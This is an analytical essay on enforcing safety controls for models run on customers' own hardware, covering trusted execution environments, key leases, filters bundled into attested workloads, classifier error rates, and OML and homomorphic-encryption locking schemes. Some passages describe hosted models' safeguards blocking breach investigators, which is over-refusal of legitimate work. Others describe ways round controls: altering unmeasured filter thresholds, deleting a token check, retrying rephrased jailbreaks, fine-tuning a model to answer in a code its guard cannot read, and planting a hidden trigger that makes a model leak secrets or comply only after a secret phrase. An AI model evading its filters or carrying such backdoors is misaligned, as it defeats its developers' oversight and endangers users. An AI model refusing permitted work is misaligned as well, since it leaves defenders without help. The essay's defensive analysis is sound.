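Attested hardware still helps, because a physical attack takes skill and equipment that most customers lack. This should lower the chance that any one of them leaks the model, perhaps by a lot. But well-funded criminals and intelligence services can buy the same server and work on it for as long as they like, and a single successful attack is enough to leak the model. The protection is therefore much stronger for a model rented out in a few reputable data centres than for one that anybody with suitable hardware may run at home or in an office.

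### Refusing the next key

If a machine no longer meets the conditions, WCM lets the developer withdraw access: the broker can refuse to release the key the next time the workload starts. But a workload that is already running has the key in its protected memory and will continue until someone restarts it, unless the developer has built in an earlier stop.

One option is to lease the key. The approved software contacts the broker every day, for example, and wipes the key if the broker does not renew permission. The customer cannot remove this rule without changing the software's measurement, so the rule should hold as long as the TEE is secure and the customer cannot turn back the software's clock. A short lease limits the damage from a machine that turns out to be unsafe, but it makes the model depend on a connection. With a one-day lease, a hospital that loses its network on Friday evening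 has no model by Sunday. A one-year lease would outlast almost any outage, but a machine that failed its checks in January could keep running the model until December.

Spina and colleagues argue that most current attestation checks a machine only when it starts, so it misses an attacker who breaks in later. Their framework keeps gathering evidence while the workload runs, by default every 60 seconds. It looks for unexpected programs, connections to unknown addresses and changes to the operating system's core. If a check fails, the organisation relying on the results can withdraw access to keys.

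The draft describes several limits of this monitoring. An attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour will not trigger an alarm. Nor can anyone force a compromised machine to report its own break-in, so the framework treats prolonged silence as a failure. Under such a rule, an encrypted model would eventually stop running if it lost its network connection, even if the cause was only a legitimate customer's faulty router.

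If a manufacturer learns that someone has extracted a chip's signing key, it can also revoke that chip's certificate, and brokers will stop sending keys to anyone who uses it. Once the attacker has copied the weights, revocation cannot recall them, and refusing keys inconveniences only the customers who still use the official version.

### Hardware and speed in late 2026

Almost all the evidence on GPUs concerns NVIDIA's server products. OPAQUE tested the H100. Asad and Grunseid measured the newer B200, and Yin and Wang measured the B300, the H200 and the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a 96-gigabyte card that fits a smaller server. Some of these GPUs can also be rented. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents support for confidential virtual machines with H100s. The cloud company CoreWeave announced plans to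 extend NVIDIA's third-generation confidential computing to servers with NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which it expected to offer in the last quarter of 2026.

None of these is a consumer graphics card, so someone with a gaming card at home is unlikely to satisfy a broker that requires GPU evidence. This requirement excludes many of the people who run open models today. Offices, hospitals and universities with suitable servers are more realistic users.

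For them, speed need not be a serious obstacle, although the measured slowdowns vary a great deal.

| Hardware | Task and set-up | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Generating text, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | Running a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Running the same model | About 3% |
| One B200 | Generating text, with unpatched software | 35–39% |
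| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Generating text with vLLM | About 10% |
| B300 | Serving language models | 13–27% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, and the others come from Yin and Wang, who work for Phala. Both companies have a stake in confidential computing. Yin and Wang had the B300 only for a limited time, so many of their figures come from single runs, and small differences in their results mean little.

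Both teams found that the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The delay arises because the processor and the GPU must encrypt what they send each other. Asad and Grunseid found that the time to send the GPU one command rose from 3.5 microseconds without protection to 15.7 with it. Their artificial text-generation step, with about 181 commands, took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they bundled all the commands into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

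On the B300, changing one scheduling setting in vLLM recovered 57% of the speed lost in confidential mode. A loader designed for this mode cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 287 seconds to 8.4. The developer of an encrypted release already chooses the approved software, so it can make these changes once for all customers.

Very large models raise a problem of trust as well as speed. A model with a trillion weights would fill most of the memory of eight B300s, so those GPUs must work as a group. The software that connects them, Fabric Manager, runs on the host. Yin and Wang found that a tenant can check the GPUs themselves but cannot yet get attestation evidence about Fabric Manager or the routes it sets up. A cloud customer can perhaps rely on the provider to run the right version, but a developer who distrusts the machine's owner can't rely on the owner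 to do so. The models affected include those most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

### Protecting part of a model

Many phones and some personal computers have a small TEE in the main processor but nothing comparable in the GPU. Several designs try to work within this limit by putting a small part of the model, or a small secret needed to run it, inside the TEE. The GPU does the rest of the computation with weights that the user can read.

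*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for such a scheme. It should still protect the model after someone copies the files, authorise each request separately, resist reverse engineering while the model runs, and add very little delay. Authorisation here means permission to use the model at all, so a scheme could meet this requirement without checking the content of requests.

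A developer can protect a large file with a small secret by reordering the weights. For example, with weights 3 and 4 and inputs 5 and 2, the correct answer is 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23. The developer publishes the weights in the wrong order, as 4 and 3, which gives 26. The TEE stores the secret order and swaps the inputs to match, so the GPU computes 4 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 23. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the TEE would reorder only 4,096 numbers, while the GPU would do nearly 17 million multiplications.

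But a user who can see the numbers entering and leaving the TEE can match them and work out the secret order. A practical scheme therefore has to disguise the numbers as well, or do another step of the calculation inside the TEE, and either option takes more time.

Keeping whole layers inside the TEE hides more of the model, but the main processor runs them much more slowly than a GPU would. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 equal layers and takes up 14 gigabytes. The machine must read every weight once to produce each token. If the processor reads 50 gigabytes a second, the GPU reads 1,000, and passing data between them takes negligible time, the trade-off looks like this:

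| Layers inside the TEE | Weights the user can read | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71 |
| 2 | 94% | 33 |
| 8 | 75% | 12 |
| All 32 | None | 4 |

Hiding even two layers cuts the model's speed by more than half and leaves nearly all the weights exposed. The user could also record the hidden layers' inputs and outputs and train replacements that behave the same way. This takes some skill and computing power, but likely far less than training a new model, because so much of the original is exposed.

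As with partly encrypted files, the exposed weights may keep the general ability that a safety rule is meant to control. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this field, describes CoreGuard, a scheme that addresses this concern more directly than most. CoreGuard's designers worry about "foundational capability stealing", in which someone takes a model from a device and uses its general reasoning ability for other tasks. To control misuse, such a scheme would have to ensure that the exposed weights were of little use even after a capable attacker had retrained them. It would also still depend on a TEE in a device to which the attacker can have physical access.

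## Putting the safety policy inside the protected workload

A developer that decides which software may receive the key can also require that software to contain a safety filter. The weights and the filter then reach the customer's machine as one measured package. If the customer deletes the filter or edits a line of it, the package's hash changes and the broker withholds the key. As long as the hardware protects its secrets, the customer cannot run the model without the filter.

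### One package, one hash

Suppose a hospital runs an encrypted model of this kind on its own server. A doctor's question passes through four steps.

1. The doctor's program sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
2. An input guard labels the prompt. If the label is "forbidden", the workload returns a refusal and never passes the prompt to the main model.
3. The main model writes an answer, using weights that are readable only in protected memory.
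4. An output guard labels the answer before any of it leaves the TEE.

Attestation shows which program started, but not that the program calls the guard every time. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a program's presence does not guarantee that it will run. Unmeasured settings are another weak point. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized settings and other components outside the measurement when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. Suppose the guard scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. If that threshold is in an unmeasured file, the customer can raise it to 1 so that the guard blocks nothing, without changing the hash. The measurement therefore has to include the threshold, the guard's own weights and any fixed instructions given to the main model.

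Gloria Z also describes how a data centre's owner can show an inspector a compliant virtual machine and start a second, unmonitored one on the same hardware. Encryption mostly closes this gap for the encrypted model, because the second machine cannot get the key. The owner can still run other models there, but the developer's rules never covered those.

### Near relatives

No known product or paper uses this design to enforce safety rules on encrypted weights, although small or unpublished projects may exist. The companies that release keys to attested hardware mostly want to protect trade secrets. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, quoted by Help Net Security, says builders need proof about where their "intellectual property" will be unlocked. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lets the model provider define the approved workload, also to protect its intellectual property. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's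 *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers models that run on a customer's premises and requires the model's owner to confirm that the workload is the authorised one. That check is meant to ensure that the software does not copy or leak the weights.

Any of these systems could include a safety filter without new cryptography, since the hash covers whatever software the developer approves. Gloria Z proposes a similar design, with safety classifiers, access control and an audit log inside the attested workload. But that proposal is about proving to outsiders what a data centre runs, and nobody appears to have built such a system for weights that customers hold.

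*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system. It addresses the opposite problem, in which a company offers an AI agent online and claims to run a safety filter, and its users want to know whether it does. The company puts an open-source filter in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and loads its private agent behind it. For each input *x* and response *r*, the hardware signs the measurement of the filter program together with Hash(*x*, *r*). A user can check the signature offline in about 5 milliseconds.

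The researchers then tested the check by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected every change. Filtering and answering took 25–38% longer than without the TEE, but the times varied so much between requests that these percentages are rough. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as the small one they compared it with, but the difference was only 18 cents an hour, which would add little to the cost of a GPU server.

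An encrypted release would use the same cryptography with the roles reversed, because the user would run the machine and the developer would check it. It would also have to put more inside the TEE than Jin and colleagues did. They called both the filter model and the main model, GPT-5.1, through outside services, so their TEE contained only the program that made the calls. They warn that the late-loaded agent can bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the TEE, and suggest accepting only prompts and other text that cannot be executed. A developer of an encrypted model would need the same rule for anything its customers add.

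### Hosted controls on a customer's machine

The controls of a hosted service survive the move to a customer's machine to very different degrees.

| Control | On the customer's machine | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive | The customer cannot change the weights |
| Safety classifiers | Survive | The measurement covers the guard and its settings |
| Identity checks | Survive for organisations | The broker knows who is asking for the key |
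| Monitoring across requests | Survives on one machine only | To cover more, logs must leave the machine |
| Account bans | Delayed | The key must expire |
| Updates | Delayed | The key must expire |
| Withdrawal | Delayed | The key must expire |

Refusals benefit most from this protection, because abliteration and hostile fine-tuning both require access to the weights, which the customer cannot read. Text-only jailbreaks remain possible, such as Mindgard's attack on Kimi 2.6, which took a week according to CBS News. A developer could block that kind of attack by fixing the system instructions as part of the measured package, but many customers want to write their own, and other jailbreaks work without changing the instructions.

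To apply different rules to different customers, the developer can approve two packages with the same weights, one with a stricter filter than the other, and use the broker to control which customers get the less strict one. The broker can identify only the organisation, not the individual user. To check individual users, the workload could require a signature from an authorisation service before it answers. Gloria Z suggests that a similar check could use a zero-knowledge proof of age, which shows that someone is old enough without revealing who they are.

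### Thirty days offline

Suppose each key lasts 30 days and a customer's machine renews its key on 1 March. On 2 March the developer discovers that the model gives usable help with a nerve agent and withdraws the model. The broker stops renewing keys, but if the customer disconnects the machine, the model keeps running until 31 March. A withdrawn model can therefore run offline for up to 30 more days, depending on when its machine last renewed the key.

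If renewal dates are spread evenly, machines can keep running for an average of 15 days, and a third can still run after 20. In practice the average would probably be longer. Software that renews every day, so that a short network fault never stops the hospital's work, leaves nearly every machine with almost the full 30 days. At 100 tokens per second, a machine can generate about 259 million tokens in 30 days.

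The workload can also check for a withdrawal notice whenever it is online and stop at once if it finds one. For honest customers, it would stop the same day. The delay remains for customers who disconnect from the network, and some of them will be the people the developer most wants to stop.

Repairs to the filter take just as long to reach everyone. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to use controls they can update quickly because, as Help Net Security reports, retrained weights may lag behind new threats. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the developer of an encrypted model can approve a repaired package and stop renewing keys for the old one. A customer who prefers the old filter can keep it until its key expires. Keys that expire sooner reduce all these delays but leave customers less time to work offline.

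### How accurate the filters are

The best published results for safety classifiers come from hosted models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, reports that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage successor that uses less computation. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's intermediate values, checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary users' queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that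 made the model answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

A probe fits well in a protected workload because it needs the main model's intermediate values, which the workload has and the customer cannot see. The second-stage classifier fits less well. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. A large service can share one copy of the classifier among many copies of the main model, but a hospital's server would have to keep its own copy in memory and leave it idle most of the time. At two bytes per parameter, a classifier with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, a sixth of the memory on a 96-gigabyte graphics card. The 1% figure therefore understates the overhead on a small machine.

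Other developers would probably start with openly released classifiers, which can be much less accurate. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that the public sent to a demonstration chatbot. The classifier caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones.

Newer classifiers may do better, but comparisons are at an early stage. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested a range of them, including NVIDIA's own, on 7,232 prompts. Some models caught more harmful prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single model is the best choice. The test covered only prompts, so it does not show how well any of these models would work as an output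 guard. That is a serious gap for this design, since an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer.

### Ten real alarms among a thousand

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 10 are seriously harmful. If the filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise on average 9.5 true alarms (10 × 0.95) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001). The table repeats the calculation with two other sets of error rates.

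| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1 in 54 |
| 54% | 11% | 5.4 | 110,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The second row uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's newer system. The last row uses Llama Guard 3's results on ToxicChat, which may not apply to a hospital's traffic or to questions about weapons.

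If the filter only blocks requests, 1,000 false alarms in a million are tolerable, because most people who are refused will rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But someone has to review each alarm before a customer is banned or reported, because about 99 of every 100 alarms in the first row flag an innocent person. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 alarms takes one person 83 hours.

On a hosted service, the company's staff can do this work. In an encrypted release, the developer may not be able to see the data, and customers buy such products because nobody else can see it. NVIDIA lists operational logs among the things the model provider is not trusted with, and lets the customer decide how long to keep them. Cohere designed its encrypted service so that neither the model supplier nor the service operator can read prompts or answers.

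The customer could review the alarms itself. A bank's compliance office may well want to know if an employee asks how to write malware. But this doesn't help when the organisation itself is misusing the model, and someone who runs the model alone would be reviewing their own requests.

### What leaves the machine

The developer can be involved only if some information leaves the machine. The workload could send just a daily count of alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a hospital that makes 10,000 requests a day would report about 10 false alarms, so a count of 200 would stand out but a single harmful request would not. Sending the text of each flagged exchange would give the developer far more information, but it would also reveal about 100 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, and a hospital's exchanges may contain patients' details.

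Gloria Z suggests sending flagged exchanges to a second private AI system, which makes the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. If this system clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the true ones, about 20 of the original 1,010 or so flagged exchanges remain, and half of those are true alarms. A person could review 20, but would still have to read someone's private text. In practice, the second system will also clear some true alarms by mistake.

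The customer can also use attestation to check what the workload sends. If the software's source code is public, the customer can confirm that the running version reports only counts. NVIDIA describes the parties agreeing in advance on logging rules and permitted network connections, with outside audits where the stakes are high. The developer has a harder time ensuring that the reports arrive, because the customer controls the network connection. The developer can program the workload to stop if its reports aren't acknowledged, but then the model no longer works offline.

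### Trying again

The lack of monitoring also weakens the filter itself. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that recognises the topic may block every version of a request, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. On a hosted service, 14 attempts would probably leave a dozen or more alarms on one account, and the company could close the account. An isolated machine keeps no such record unless the developer builds one in.

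Jin and colleagues note that because their filter is open source, a dishonest operator can study it and prepare a jailbreak in advance. A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the filter along with the model, so that attackers see only its decisions. However, the customer then has to trust a filter it cannot inspect, and an attacker can still test the filter repeatedly.

The workload could count its alarms and wipe the key after, say, 20 in a day. The hospital with 10 false alarms on an average day would occasionally reach that limit by chance. Restarting the workload must not reset the count, so either the broker has to store it or the machine needs memory that its owner cannot roll back. These are ordinary engineering problems, but storing the count with the broker again requires a connection.

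### When the text does not reveal the purpose

Some errors would remain even if the safety check understood text perfectly. In July 2026, for example, the safeguards of hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators in their work on the break-in. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among those models. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that the investigators then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse and contain the attack. GLM 5.2's MIT licence required no registration and set no limits on use.

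An investigator analyzing an intruder's program asks how it got past a login check, which weakness it used and whether it still works after a fix. An attacker who wants to reuse the program asks the same questions, possibly in the same words. A filter that uses only the text has to treat identical requests alike, however accurate it is. If 2 of every 100 people who send such a request are attackers, blocking it stops 98 defenders along with the 2 attackers, while allowing it helps all 100.

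If GLM 5.2 had been available only as an encrypted package with a similar filter, the investigators could still have protected their evidence by running it on their own servers, but they could not have switched off that filter either. This is a real drawback of the combined design, and in this case it would have affected defenders in the middle of an attack.

### Access for verified defenders

For its hosted models, OpenAI checks who the user is. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview in May of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, as part of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes the programme as access based on identity and trust, and says the new model is for a smaller group of approved partners.

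Verified users get fewer refusals from classifiers on approved tasks, but OpenAI still blocks requests that could support real harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, users of the most permissive models face stricter verification and monitoring. Individuals must turn on stronger account security, while organisations can instead confirm that their staff use phishing-resistant login. These rules make sense because a criminal who stole an account would get access to the permissive model.

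In an encrypted release, a developer could also give verified security teams wider permission by having the broker send them the key to a package with a looser filter. OpenAI supervises such users more closely, but a developer could hardly supervise a package on a customer's isolated server. The developer could require logs from the permissive package, or give it a key that expires after one day rather than the ordinary package's 30. Security teams that handle confidential evidence might refuse to share logs, and a team that has cut its network connections to contain an attack could not renew a one-day key.

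Defenders would also have to enrol before an incident. Hugging Face needed help on a particular day, and a two-week verification process would have been no use. Large companies with security departments may enrol in advance, but a small charity probably won't think of it until after a break-in.

### Fine-tuning without handing over the weights

Many people choose open models because they can fine-tune them, and a protected workload could allow some of this. The customer would supply training examples, an approved program would train the model inside the TEE, and the changed weights would stay encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention fine-tuning as another use of confidential computing but leave it out of their design.

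The most cautious developer would let customers add only instructions and reference documents, which change no weights. A more permissive developer could allow an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the workload trains on the customer's examples and adds to the unchanged model. An adapter for a regional language or a hospital's style of notes might cover much of what customers want. It is easy to switch off, but even a small adapter can be harmful, because a little training can undo refusals. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, and that with enough data users can undo any model's safeguards.

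After fine-tuning, the developer can no longer count on refusals and has to rely mainly on the guard. A hostile customer could attack the guard too, for example by training the model to answer in a private code that the guard cannot read. The workload could screen the training examples first, but Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised training data as an open problem. They set this problem aside for developers who offer fine-tuning as a trial before publishing the weights. Such developers want to see realistic misuse and will not block it, so users have little reason to hide it. In a permanent encrypted release, the developer does want to block misuse, which gives users a reason to hide it.

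A changed model also needs a new safety check, which could run without anyone seeing the customer's data:

1. The training program encrypts the new weights and records their hash.
2. An approved test program, also inside the TEE, runs a secret set of harmful and harmless prompts and compares the answers with limits set by the developer.
3. If the model passes, the test program signs the hash.
4. The inference program loads only weights whose hash carries that signature.

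Jin and colleagues cite a related method called attestable audits, which lets users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a given set of tests. Each new version must be tested again, which takes 50 minutes with 10,000 prompts, 300-token answers and a server that produces 1,000 tokens per second. That is a minor delay for a company that updates its model once a month, but a researcher who tries 20 versions a day would need almost 17 hours of testing daily.

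The tests have to check for harm directly, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in the joint paper covered by Help Net Security. Hidden triggers are a harder problem. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which then revealed a project's passwords and keys when the trigger appeared. A customer could similarly train a model to refuse harmful requests during testing but comply after a secret phrase. The test program would sign the hash, and only the guard could then block the harmful answers. A developer worried about this could limit fine-tuning to verified customers or to models whose misuse would do less damage.

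## Cryptographic permission for each use

Every rule inside a protected workload holds only if the customer cannot break into the chip. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) ask in *OML* whether a developer could keep control even when the user can read and change everything on the machine. Anyone could download the model, but it would give good answers only to inputs that the developer had individually approved.

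OML stands for Open-access, Monetizable and Loyal. "Open-access" means people can run the model on their own machines, much like a compiled program whose source code they cannot read. "Monetizable" means the owner can charge for each use. "Loyal" means the model enforces the owner's rules before it answers, so the owner doesn't have to sue afterwards. The paper first appeared in November 2024, and its authors have since revised it. Six of the twelve list an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, which promotes the scheme, so they have a stake in its success.

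### A token for each input

The owner starts with an ordinary model *M* and turns it into a locked model *L*, which needs both an input *x* and a permission token *p*. To get a token, the user computes *h*(*x*), a short value that stands for the input, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it uses its secret key *k* to compute

*p* = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*),

where σ might be a digital signature. Changing one letter of the prompt changes *h*(*x*), so a token for one prompt does not work for another.

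The value *h*(*x*) can be a commitment, which fixes the input without revealing it. A plain hash would hide short prompts poorly, because the owner could hash a list of likely questions and look for a match. Mixing a random number into the hash prevents this. The user must also give the model this number so that it can repeat the calculation.

Cheng and colleagues want the locked model to meet four conditions, in which *d* measures how far apart two outputs are and *T* is the computing cost:

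1. Authorisation: a user who submits *h*(*x*) and gets approval receives a token that works for *x*.
2. Fidelity: with a valid token, *d*(*L*(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε_utility.
3. Protection: with an invalid token, *d*(*L*(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.
4. Overhead: *T*(*L*) ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) × *T*(*M*).

Suppose *d* runs from 0 to 1 and the owner chooses tolerances of 0.02, 0.6 and 0.1. An approved answer then differs from the original model's answer by at most 0.02, an unapproved one differs by more than 0.6, and an answer that used to take 10 seconds takes at most 11.

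The protection condition does not guarantee that an unapproved answer is useless. Two recipes for the same poison can have few words in common, so a measure that compares wording would put them far apart. For safety, *d* would have to measure how much an answer helps someone do harm, which is much harder to compute.

### Two games for an attacker

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. In both OML games, the attacker has white-box access to the locked model and can obtain valid tokens for up to *N* inputs.

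In the extraction game, the attacker tries to build a copy that works without tokens. A referee then draws a new input at random from the model's normal range, and the attacker wins if the copy's answer is within ε_utility of the original's. In the forgery game, the referee shows the attacker a new input, and the attacker wins by producing a token that makes the locked model answer it properly. A scheme is secure at a given level if no attacker limited to a stated amount of time and number of tokens can win with more than a stated probability.

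These games are better suited to protecting an owner's revenue than to preventing misuse. Suppose 1% of normal prompts are about chemistry, and an attacker extracts a copy that answers those perfectly and fails at everything else. The attacker wins the extraction game only 1% of the time, so the scheme could count as secure at the 1% level even though the attacker has the dangerous part of the model. If the tolerance is 0.02, a copy whose answers are all off by 0.03 never wins, but it would be nearly as useful as the original. A safety version of the game would draw its test inputs from dangerous topics and count a rough copy as a win for the attacker.

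### Deleting the check

The simplest way to build a locked model is to wrap the ordinary one in a signature check:

*L*(*x*, *p*) = *M*(*x*) if *p* is a valid signature on *h*(*x*), and nothing otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues use this design as an example of one that fails. The inference program has one instruction that checks the token and another that runs the model, so a user can delete the check and run the model even if the signature is impossible to forge. Users of ordinary open models can remove a safety classifier in the same way.

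The paper's solution is to build the check into the model's own arithmetic, so that removing the check damages the model. One suggestion is to change ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, from max(*z*, 0) to max(*z*, 1 − *v*), where *v* is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it is not. With a valid token, −2 becomes 0 and 0.5 stays 0.5, as in ordinary ReLU. With an invalid token, both become 1, and after many layers the model's answer is nonsense.

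However, the user can set *v* to 1 everywhere. The user can find *v* by running the same prompt with a valid and an invalid token and looking for the first intermediate value that differs. The owner can make *v* harder to find by obfuscating the software, for example by renaming parts of the program, scrambling the order of its steps and adding fake branches or extra layers. Cheng and colleagues concede that a dedicated team will eventually break any such obfuscation. If that team publishes one copy of the unlocked model, others can run it without a valid token.

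The weights have to stay hidden even while the model is running. If the token carried something the model needs, such as a key that decrypts the weights, there would be no check to bypass. But the first approved run would expose the weights permanently, because every prompt uses the same ones.

### What ideal obfuscation would prove

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can query the model on every input and record the outputs. Otherwise, the attacker can train a copy on more and more outputs until the error disappears.

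The result is correct but has little bearing on real attackers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to try. The same argument applies to any hosted model that answers every question. If a locked file contains a public key for checking signatures, an attacker with unlimited computing power wouldn't even need the owner's help, because they could try every possible signature until one worked. Like most cryptography, OML therefore has to rely on attackers having limited computing power.

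The second theorem is that a secure scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for the model. iO guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The owner would modify the simple wrapper to return noise when the signature is invalid, then publish an obfuscated version.

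The proof against forgery is correct. Obfuscation does not change what the program computes, so the program still needs a valid signature to give a good answer to a new prompt, and an attacker would have to break the signature scheme to forge one.

The proof against extraction relies on a second program that the paper does not show to exist. This program would give the same outputs as the wrapper, but its check could not be separated from the model. Since the two programs look alike once obfuscated, an attacker who could strip the check from the wrapper could also strip it from the second program, contradicting the assumption that this is impossible. If every equivalent program reveals the model, the obfuscated wrapper may reveal it too.

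Obfuscation also cannot protect a model if its answers reveal it. In the earlier toy model with a single secret weight, one approved answer reveals the weight, so an attacker with one token always wins the extraction game, however well the owner has hidden the program. The theorem therefore also requires that nobody can learn the model from the answers the owner approves.

Nobody can yet use iO for a language model. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction based on well-founded assumptions, but Cheng and colleagues say iO has severe problems with scale and speed. They use it to show what would be sufficient in theory and do not recommend it for practical use.

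### Learning the model from approved answers

The third theorem deals with the problem in the toy example. It says that an attacker can learn the model, with an average squared error of at most ε and a chance of failure of at most δ, after collecting

*N* ≥ *C* × (*D* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

approved answers. Here *C* is an unspecified constant, and *D* is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner must issue fewer tokens than this.

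Staying below the limit is necessary in theory, because above it an attacker who finds the best-fitting model will succeed. It is not sufficient, because the theorem doesn't rule out a cleverer attack that needs fewer answers. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a secret weight and adds up the results. Its pseudo-dimension is 1,000, so with *C* = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the small term in δ, the formula gives 10 million answers. But an attacker who chooses the inputs can learn every weight exactly from 1,000 answers, by setting each input in turn to 1 and the rest to 0 and reading that input's weight from the answer.

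An appendix to the paper nevertheless treats this kind of figure as a minimum cost of attack that applies "no matter how clever and how powerful the attacker is". It multiplies the number of answers needed by the price per answer. At one cent per answer, copying the 1,000-weight model would cost $100,000 or more by this calculation, but the attack above costs $10.

For large models, the formula gives numbers too big to be useful. Nobody knows the exact pseudo-dimension of a language model with 8 billion weights, but using the number of weights as a rough stand-in and keeping the other values gives a limit of 80 trillion answers. An owner who issued a million tokens a day would reach it after about 219,000 years. Even then, finding the best-fitting model might take more computing power than anyone has, so the limit isn't a sharp threshold in either direction for real attackers.

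A realistic attacker would probably need far fewer answers. The attacker can start from another open model that already has good general abilities, ask only about the abilities that model lacks, and learn from hundreds of tokens in each reply. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. Cheng and colleagues list distillation among the attacks on their fingerprinting method, and say that the new model might match the original's performance.

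An owner could instead set the limit by measuring how many answers an attacker needs to train a good copy. Suppose the result is one million. The limit would have to cover all users together, because one attacker can open 1,000 accounts. A single hospital that makes 10,000 requests a day would then use it up in 100 days. A low limit makes the model nearly useless to honest customers. Refusing tokens for dangerous prompts keeps those answers out of the attacker's training data, but the attacker may still learn a good deal from permitted questions on related topics.

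### Running the model on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption is the paper's main candidate for keeping the weights hidden while the model runs. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) supports any combination of addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers. The process has four steps.

1. The owner creates a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts.
2. The owner rewrites the model as a series of additions and multiplications, encrypts the weights and publishes the result. Other functions in the model have to become polynomials, and some encryption schemes also require whole numbers, which can make the answers less accurate.
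3. The user encrypts a prompt with the public key and runs the whole model on encrypted numbers.
4. The user sends the encrypted answer and a permission token to the owner, who decrypts the answer if the token is valid.

This leaves no check that the user could delete. The user can edit the program, but its output is still encrypted, and only the owner can read it. The user can see the model's architecture but not its weights, which makes the model much harder to study or fine-tune than an ordinary open release.

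The owner also has to know what it is decrypting, but a ciphertext doesn't show which calculation produced it. A user could get a token for a question about the capital of France and then submit the encrypted answer to a different question. Worse, the user could submit part of the encrypted weight file, and the owner would decrypt the weights and send them back. If one ciphertext holds 10,000 weights, an attacker could recover an 8-billion-weight model with 800,000 such requests.

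To prevent this, the user must prove that the ciphertext came from running the published model on the approved input. The scheme is not secure without such a proof, although Cheng and colleagues describe a proof of usage as optional. Proving a calculation as long as a language model's would add to the computation required.

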